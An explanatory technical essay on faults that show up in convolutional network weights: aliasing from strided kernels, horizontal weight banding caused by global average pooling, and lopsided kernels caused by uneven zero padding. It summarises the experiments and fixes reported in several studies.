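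Such a picture depends on a particular photograph as well as the weights, and the reverse pass can add a grid pattern. It places copies of an 11-pixel kernel every 4 pixels, so along one direction three out of four pixels lie under three copies and the fourth lies under two. In two dimensions, the overlap varies between four copies and nine. The overlap is more even for 7-pixel kernels at a stride of 2, where it varies between nine and sixteen. Some of the artefacts could therefore have come from the reverse pass, and their disappearance doesn't prove that the network had been confusing fine stripes with coarse ones.

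A layer can keep information even when one of its channels aliases, because several filters that respond to the same stripes at different offsets can resolve the ambiguity together. In AlexNet's first layer, each step of the stride covers 4×4×3 = 48 new pixel values and produces 96 outputs. Ribeiro and Schön (2021), in *How Convolutional Neural Networks Deal with Aliasing*, found that such redundancy between channels was important when networks had to tell oscillations apart. They also found that an image classifier could have learned filters to prevent aliasing in its intermediate layers but had not.

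Optimised inputs could also have revealed the frequency gap if someone had made one for each of the 96 filters with only a norm penalty, because each input would have copied its filter. A smoothness penalty would have faded the images of the finest filters and made the layer look coarser than it was. In the second layer, the gradient passes through the same widely spaced filters, so an optimised input might well have shown a grid. But random shifts and smoothness penalties are meant to remove that kind of pattern, and a researcher who removed it would probably have thought the picture had improved.

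Optimised inputs would also have failed to reveal the dominant filters that led Zeiler and Fergus to limit each filter's root-mean-square weight to 0.1. If the input's norm is fixed, a filter and a copy with weights four times as large have the same optimised input and differ only in their response. The limit mattered most in the first layer, where pixel values ran from about −128 to 128. For example, a 7×7×3 filter at the limit has a response of 147 × 0.1 × 50 = 735 to a patch with the same pattern and a root-mean-square value of 50. At four times the limit, the response would be 2,940. Zeiler and Fergus call the limit crucial, but they give no error rate for a network trained without it.

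### Aliasing in later networks

A kernel's size alone can reveal a risk of aliasing. Vasconcelos, Romijnders and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Aliasing on Generalization in Deep Convolutional Networks*, point out that a 7×7 kernel is large enough to learn a blur, which would remove fine patterns before the stride discards positions. A 1×1 kernel can't, because its single weight scales coarse and fine patterns equally. ResNets use 1×1 kernels with a stride of 2 on some of their *skip connections*, which carry a layer's input past the next few layers. These kernels discard three out of four positions without blurring first.

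Vasconcelos and colleagues added fixed blurring filters at places like these in ResNets and EfficientNets. This raised accuracy on ordinary images, and raised it more on corrupted ones. Adding blur where it was unnecessary according to the theory lowered accuracy, which makes it less likely that any extra blur would have helped.

Linse and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant change in accuracy on their flower photographs when they blurred the input to the three strided skip connections in ResNet-18. Their own network, which has fixed edge kernels, did need the blur. They suggest that ResNet-18 copes better because it applies many different kernels to each channel, so some detect what others miss. Aliasing may still matter more in tasks that depend on exact positions. In *Spatial Frequency Modulation for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), accuracy at labelling individual pixels fell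 as the share of aliased detail rose, although this is only a correlation.

ConvNeXt also returns to a stride of 4, starting with 4×4 kernels that move 4 pixels at a time and so never overlap. *Repeating versus Nonrepeating Fast Radio Bursts* (2025), which uses ConvNeXt to classify signals from space, contrasts this with the standard ResNet, where a 7×7 convolution with stride 2 and a pooling step together shrink the image by the same factor. The base version of ConvNeXt computes 128 outputs from each patch of 48 values, so its first layer need not lose information. ConvNeXt networks are accurate, so a large stride can't be a serious fault in every design.

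### Horizontal bands in the last layers

Ludwig Schubert, who worked on *Weight Banding*, accidentally found the horizontal bands in factorised last-layer weights and took them for a bug. The bands appeared in InceptionV1, ResNet50 and VGG19, but not in AlexNet.

Schubert, Petrov and their colleagues suspected the pooling at the end of the network. Many classifiers finish with *global average pooling*, which *Network In Network* (2013) proposed as a replacement for fully connected layers. It reduces each channel to its average over all positions. If a 7×7 channel has one response of 49 and zeros elsewhere, the average is 1 wherever that response occurs, so the final classification layer gets no information about its position. In AlexNet, the fully connected layer has separate weights for each position, and these weights vary strongly with vertical position.

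The researchers built a simplified network that reliably produced bands, and changed one thing at a time. They then repeated the two most informative changes on the three well-known networks, training each from scratch:

| Change | Simplified network | InceptionV1 and ResNet50 | VGG19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Horizontal bands | Horizontal bands | Horizontal bands |
| Training images turned by 90° | Vertical bands | Vertical bands | Vertical bands |
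| No pooling before the fully connected layer | No bands | No bands | Bands remain |
| Averaging along each row only | No bands in the last layer, clear bands in the one before | Not tested | Not tested |

The rotation result is the most decisive. Bands caused by a software fault or a numerical quirk would not be expected to turn with the photographs, so their direction must come from the images. The result of removing the pooling is also strong evidence, but the change gave the simplified network's fully connected layer 49 times as many weights, and the network overfitted. VGG19 is an unexplained exception.

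*Weight Banding* explains the bands as a way to preserve information about vertical arrangement that pooling would otherwise destroy. To see how this could work, suppose one channel detects sky and another detects grass, each with a response of 1. A unit's kernels are three positions high, with weights (1, 0, 0) for sky and (0, 0, 1) for grass, and its bias is −1. With sky two rows above grass, the unit gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 at the row between them. If the scene is upside down, the unit gives 0 everywhere. The unit's average over the whole image therefore differs between the two scenes, although the averages of the sky and grass channels are the same. Repeating the weights across the kernel's width makes a horizontal band.

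The experiments do not test whether trained networks use their bands this way. If they do, averaging only along rows should make bands unnecessary, since the classifier then receives the height of each response. Bands vanished from the last layer but were clear in the layer before it, which surprised the researchers. One could test the explanation by shuffling the rows of the banded kernels and measuring which classes are classified less accurately, or by trying to predict an object's height from the averaged channels with and without bands. The researchers say they don't know whether banding is good or bad for a network.

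Optimised inputs would probably not have exposed banding. An image for one unit might show sky above grass, which looks like an ordinary fact about landscapes. To discover banding, a viewer would have to notice that hundreds of units with different subjects all respond to vertical order and hardly at all to horizontal position. Optimising a whole channel makes this harder, because it repeats the pattern across the image. The factorised weights reduce the subject to a colour and leave only the arrangement, so the similarity between units stands out.

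No published work seems to have replicated the banding experiments in newer convolutional networks. ConvNeXt would be a good candidate because it also averages each channel before classifying. Its last-layer kernels are mostly crosses, not bands, but each spatial kernel acts on only one channel. A fair comparison would first combine each block's spatial kernels with the 1×1 weights that follow them, then look for bands.

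### Lopsided average kernels

Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Mind the Pad*, started with a traffic-light detector that found a small, clearly visible light in one video frame and missed it in the next. The main difference between the frames was that the light had moved slightly up or down. In one scene, the detector gave the light a score of only 7%, far too low to count as a detection, and shifting the scene in either direction restored a high score.

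The researchers fed the detector a blank image, so any pattern in its responses had to come from the network. The first layer's responses were uniform, as expected. In the second layer, a border one pixel wide appeared because the first layer's nonzero responses were padded with zeros. The borders grew wider with depth until lines ran well into the image, and the blind spot lay along one of them. The borders also differed from side to side, so the researchers averaged all the 3×3 kernels in each layer. The averages were lopsided. In the first of these layers, for instance, the average weights were negative on the left and positive at the bottom.

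The cause they propose is a quirk of strided convolution. Take a row of six pixels with one padding zero at each end, and a kernel three pixels wide with a stride of 2:

```
six pixels      0 a b c d e f 0
kernel reads    0ab, bcd, def

seven pixels    0 a b c d e f g 0
kernel reads    0ab, bcd, def, fg0
```

With six pixels, the kernel uses the zero on the left but stops before the zero on the right, while with seven it uses both. ImageNet classifiers usually train on images 224 pixels wide, and a ResNet halves that width five times, to 112, 56, 28, 14 and 7. The input width is even at every halving, so the 3×3 kernels at these steps read padding only on the left and at the top.

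When such a layer reduces a 14×14 input to 7×7, the kernel's left column lies on zero padding at 7 of the 49 positions, while its right column never does. A weight's gradient at each position is the error multiplied by the input value beneath the weight, so the left column gets no gradient from those seven positions. The two sides of the kernel therefore train on different data, even if the photographs have no left-right bias.

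#### The fix

An image 225 pixels wide shrinks to 113, 57, 29, 15 and 8, and the padding is even at every step. Alsallakh and colleagues retrained five classifiers on 225-pixel images, made by adding a constant line of pixels to a randomly chosen side. The asymmetry shrank sharply in the ResNets whose average kernels they drew. Accuracy rose in all five networks, by 0.30 points (ResNet-101) to 0.61 points (MobileNet).

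The gains are small, and evenly applied padding may not be their only cause, because the final channels also grow from 7×7 to 8×8 and the classifier averages over 64 positions instead of 49. The evidence about the kernels is stronger. Average kernels also became symmetrical at 224 pixels when the network filled the border with values from the opposite side of the image, or when it treated the border as missing data. VGG shrinks its channels with pooling steps that use no padding, and its average kernels stayed mostly symmetrical at either image size.

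For the traffic-light detector, the researchers replaced the zeros with a mirror image of the pixels along the border. Lights in the former blind spot became detectable even before any retraining. The kernels were still lopsided at that point, so lopsided kernels alone don't create a blind spot; the zeros have to be there too. After retraining, average precision, a standard score for detectors, had risen. It counts a detection only if the predicted box overlaps the true one by a minimum share of their combined area:

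| Minimum overlap | Zero padding | Mirror padding |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80.24% | 83.20% |
| 50% | 49.58% | 57% |
| 75% | 3.7% | 8.44% |

The right and bottom borders remained difficult, since the detector's input size still led to uneven padding.

#### Why averaging worked

Averaging the kernels in a layer reveals any skew they all share, much as factorisation brings out patterns too weak to see in any one kernel. A single lopsided kernel isn't suspicious, because every edge detector is lopsided, but the kernels in a layer point in many directions and mostly cancel in the average. With 512 input and 512 output channels, averaging shrinks independent patterns to about 1/512 of their strength, while a shared skew survives.

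Optimising an input offers no comparable way to add up a weak effect. For a unit in the middle of the image, the padding may not affect the result at all. Even at the border, the optimised input would show what excites the unit most, whereas the fault was that a traffic light excited the detector too little. One could optimise an input for the same unit at every position and compare the highest scores, but running the network on a blank image reveals the affected positions much faster.

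Alsallakh, Wroge and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetries in Convolutional Weights*, turned the visual check into a score. They scale the average kernel to norm 1, call it *K*, and compare it with its seven other rotations and reflections *T*(*K*):

$$S = 1-\frac{1}{14}\sum_{T}\lVert T(K)-K\rVert.$$

A blur kernel scores 1. A kernel with zeros in its left column and ones everywhere else scores 0.62, and the vertical edge kernel scores 0.31. In an ImageNet-trained ResNet-18, the score drops sharply at some of the layers with a stride of 2. It also drops in other common architectures, mostly at or near the layers that shrink their input.

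The follow-up also shows that kernels can be asymmetrical even without padding problems. An untrained VGG-16 had low symmetry scores, so symmetry emerges during training. A VGG-16 trained to count heads didn't become very symmetrical, and neither did networks with far too little capacity. Training on mirrored copies of the images raised the scores. Low scores are therefore most suggestive of a padding problem when they appear only in the strided layers of an otherwise symmetrical network, and retraining with even padding is still the way to confirm the cause.

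In ResNet-50, four remedies made the average kernels more symmetrical: using 225-pixel images, treating the border as missing data, blurring to prevent aliasing, and spatially balanced pooling. Alsallakh, Yan and colleagues proposed the last in *Mind the Pool*, where they found that networks can overfit to the size of their training images and lose accuracy at other sizes.

The 2025 study also retrained a network that labels every pixel of an image, with the border treated as missing data. Its accuracy on the standard measure, the overlap between predicted and true regions, hardly changed, going from 60.5% to 60.7%. But its labels became more consistent. The share of pixels that kept the same label rose from 91.42% to 93.61% when the researchers mirrored an image, and from 95.42% to 98.06% when they shifted it.

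#### What averages miss

An average kernel hides faults that affect only a few filters. In *Padding Aware Neurons*, Garcia-Gasulla, Gimenez-Abalos and Martin-Torres (2023) looked for filters that detect the padded border. They judged kernels with so many channels too complicated to sort by weights, so they compared each filter's responses at the border with its strongest and weakest responses elsewhere. About 2% of the filters in ResNet-50, MobileNetV3 and GoogLeNet (InceptionV1) met their criteria. In the examples they examined, padding with reflected pixels instead of zeros made the border responses look like the others. About three-quarters of these filters detect only one side of the image. Those for the left and right would partly cancel in an average kernel, and the other 98% of filters would outweigh them anyway.

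ConvNeXt's design avoids one-sided padding. *Convolutions and More as Einsum* (2023) lists its downsampling layers as 4×4 kernels with a stride of 4 and 2×2 kernels with a stride of 2, all without padding. Its 7×7 kernels have a stride of 1 and three rows of padding on every side, so they use the padding evenly, though filters that detect the border could still develop there. An image size of 225 pixels, which solved the problem for ResNets, is not the best size for ConvNeXt, because its first layer would cover only 224 pixels and skip the last row and column.
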